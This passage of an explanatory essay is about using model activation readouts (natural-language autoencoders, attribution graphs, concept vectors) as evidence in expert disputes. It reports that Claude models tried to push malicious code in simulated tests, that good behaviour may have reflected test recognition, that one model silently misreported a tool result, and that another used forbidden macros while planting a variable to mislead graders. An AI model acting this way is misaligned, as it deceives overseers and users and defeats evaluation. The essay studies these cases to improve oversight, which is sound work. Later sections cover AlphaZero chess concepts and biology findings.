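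Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares their reports, Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer Claude models.

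A readout could be more useful here than it was in the dispute over Mythos 5's beliefs. An NLA's measure of evaluation awareness rose and fell roughly as predicted in Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers could steer a newer model's activations away from awareness and repeat the scenarios. If the attacks came back, AISI's suspicion would be right, and if they didn't, the case for better training would be much stronger, provided the steering had worked.

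### When researchers set an alarming reading aside

In the next case, the readout raised a suspicion of deception, which the researchers rejected. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an example in which a user asked the model to compute a simple sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions told it to report results accurately and said that the user could not see the tool's output. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict.

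The NLA's descriptions referred to deception and to an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Because these references did not appear at earlier tokens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that the model had registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone. Other parts of the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that number. Someone who saw only the references to deception, and not where they appeared, might conclude that the model had decided to mislead the user.

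They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both features influenced the final answer, the first more strongly.

The graph is good evidence about where 491 came from, but weaker evidence that the reply was innocent, because it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the tool. The user had asked for a computed result and would naturally assume that the tool had returned 491. The timing argument is also weaker than it looks, because NLA descriptions sometimes omit a thought even at tokens right beside an explicit statement of it. The model could therefore have had a plan before the answer without the descriptions including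 it.

The researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by repeating the experiment with one change, telling the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then mentioned the conflict, its earlier silence would look like concealment. If it still reported 491 without comment, it was probably just relying on its own arithmetic.

The same researchers kept the alarming reading in another case, from tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about whoever would grade its work and meant the variable to mislead them. Here the text supports the readout, since the variable gives false information and has no obvious purpose except to be read, whereas the reply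 of 491 was the right answer to the sum.

In both cases the developer's own staff decided how seriously to take the reading of their model. They explained their reasons and checked the doubtful case with a second method, which most readers could not do. Still, an overseer should be wary if a developer looks for a milder explanation only when the reading is alarming, because reassuring readings need the same check.

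### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Unlike the disputes so far, which were about what a model believed or intended, the AlphaZero dispute is about which chess move is best in a given position. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether AlphaZero's activations contained ideas that grandmasters could learn.

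Their method resembles a linear probe, except that nobody supplied the labels. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare a continuation it preferred with one it rejected. They looked for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, that gave the activations along the preferred line a higher score:

v·h(preferred) > v·h(rejected).

Each such v is a candidate concept. The labels came from AlphaZero's search, not from human judgments, so the method could not simply learn to predict what people think, which is the main worry about probes trained on experts' opinions.

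Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers kept only those that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on example positions, chose the full program's moves more often in positions it had not seen that involved the same concept. It counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could.

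Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They solved puzzles built around the concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

The concepts had no names and nobody could state them to the grandmasters, so each grandmaster had to work them out from examples. Kahneman and Klein think people acquire real skill in much this way.

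It is unclear how much the activations contributed to the grandmasters' improvement. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, and the concept vectors only determined which positions to show. The study had no comparison group that practised on other positions where AlphaZero's move was surprising, so it can't show that the concepts taught more than ordinary study of a stronger player would have. With four people and a limited set of puzzles, some of the improvement may also have come from practice or easier puzzles.

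The study also scored an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. This is reasonable in chess, although in most fields it would beg the question by assuming that the machine is right whenever it disagrees with the expert. AlphaZero's record against strong opponents establishes the bridge premise. The grandmasters didn't have to defer to a readout, because a player who doubts a move can analyse it with a different program or play the position out.

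### Findings in biology

Biologists have begun to use activations in a similar way, though the recorded cases fill gaps in expert labels more than they openly dispute them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a model trained on protein sequences. One feature was active on the Nudix box, a short pattern typical of a certain family of enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. Another database, InterPro, did list the pattern in that protein, so the readout was correct and the Swiss-Prot label was missing.

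A medical example came in January 2026 from Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain disease. Prima Mente's model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. The researchers examined how the model worked and found that it relied heavily on fragment length, which they describe as a new class of marker for the disease. They built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length and reported that it also worked well on a separate group of patients.

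In this case the argument does not have to rest on the bridge premise alone. The idea of what to measure came from the readout, but anyone with blood samples and confirmed diagnoses can now measure it without the model. A neurologist who doubts the finding can ask whether the lengths differ between patients and healthy people of the same age, and whether sample storage and processing could produce the same difference. She doesn't need an opinion about activations to answer either question.
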